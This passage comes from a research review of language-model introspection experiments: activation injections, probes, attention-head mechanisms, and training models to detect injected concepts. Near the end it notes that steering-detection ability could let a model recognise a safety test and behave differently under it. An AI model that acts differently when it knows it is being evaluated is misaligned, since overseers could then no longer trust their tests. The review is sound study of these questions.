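Asking where an alteration happened also avoids a bias towards "yes". Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it would answer.

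They made a strong alteration at the first layer and followed the model through its training. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model's own answers 11.1%, exactly the rate expected from guessing. By the end of base-model training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time. In a separate test with random networks and no question about alterations, a probe could still locate the change better than chance after 256 more tokens of text.

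This is because each token's activations depend on those of earlier tokens, so a large disturbance spreads to all later tokens. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can pass such a test by using easily accessible information. Passing would not show that the model could report on its reasoning.

The probe's success weakens the inference from a model's ability to locate an injected disturbance to general knowledge of its own thinking. It is not in itself evidence against introspection, because any system that reports a state correctly must have information about that state available where it forms the report, and a good enough probe should always find it. The researchers also acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the model uses the same information as the probe.

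In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how models turn such a disturbance into a report. Their prompt contained ten labelled words, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read the answer from the first token, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue. Averaged over six kinds of label, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. They correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials without an injection. The researchers had picked the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these figures are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

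The models relied on two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. To separate these roles, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. If the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none", even when the router heads carried information about the position.

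Zou and colleagues do not think the anomaly objection counts against introspection. In their view, a model that detects a change inside itself has introspected if its report depends on the change, does so internally, and does not just put the change into words. Their results support this more modest claim. Random vectors of the same size did not produce correct positions, so the models were not just responding to the amount of disturbance. The two groups of heads also play separate roles, which shows that the report is more than a direct translation of the injected concept.

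The results don't establish the second-order state that Singh and colleagues ask for. A car can have one circuit that lights a warning when a door is open and another that shows which door, without having anything like a thought about itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "introspection". Armstrong's scanner produces beliefs, so it would need more than a working alarm. How much more depends on what it takes for a network to represent something as its own state.

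### Why base models fail one test and pass another

Both Lindsey and Macar's group found that base models could not tell injection trials from controls, but Rubin's group found that a base model could locate an altered sentence almost 90% of the time. These results are compatible because detecting whether an injection occurred is a different task from locating an altered sentence.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in about 40% of injection trials, so the injections made almost no difference to its answers. A bias towards "yes" cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who says yes too readily in a hearing test will still say yes more often when there is a beep.

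A question about location presupposes that something has changed, so a model can answer it by comparing the nine sentences and giving the number of the one that stands out. Zou's router heads seem to work like this, since an injection draws their attention to the token just after the altered word. To answer yes or no, a model must also connect "something stands out" with the word "yes", and otherwise answer "no". Ordinary text provides little training for that connection. The gates that Macar and colleagues found provide it, and they were weak or absent in the base model.

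This explanation fits the results, but the studies also differed in other ways. Rubin's alterations were four times the size of the typical activation and were made at the start of the network. When they were made at a later layer, the same base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Researchers could separate the effect of the question from that of the injection by asking one base model both questions about identical injections.

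### Training models to detect injections

Training greatly improves detection. According to Macar and colleagues, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model that detected up to 95.5% of injections of concepts not used in that training and named 71.2% of them, with no false positives. Ferrara trained a model to detect alterations, and it correctly classified 100 altered trials and 100 sham ones. Macar's group made a much smaller change, training a single vector that was added to Gemma's activations at one layer. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points without any false positives.

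Such results could mean that training brings out an ability the model already had, or that it builds a detector for this one task. Macar and colleagues favour the first explanation for their vector because the layers at which injections worked best stayed much the same. That explanation is reasonable for such a small change but less clear for more extensive training, so Singh and colleagues left trained detectors out of their tests.

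Developers sometimes steer a model during safety tests to keep it from recognising the test and behaving differently, but a model that can detect steering might recognise the test anyway. Rivera and Africa's training made their model worse at refusing requests, which fits the finding that removing refusal improves detection.

A better test of what the training achieves would use states that nobody injected, such as the ones that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answer for 36 + 59. If a model trained only to detect injected concepts then began to describe its own arithmetic correctly, the improvement could not have come from a mechanism that only detects injections.
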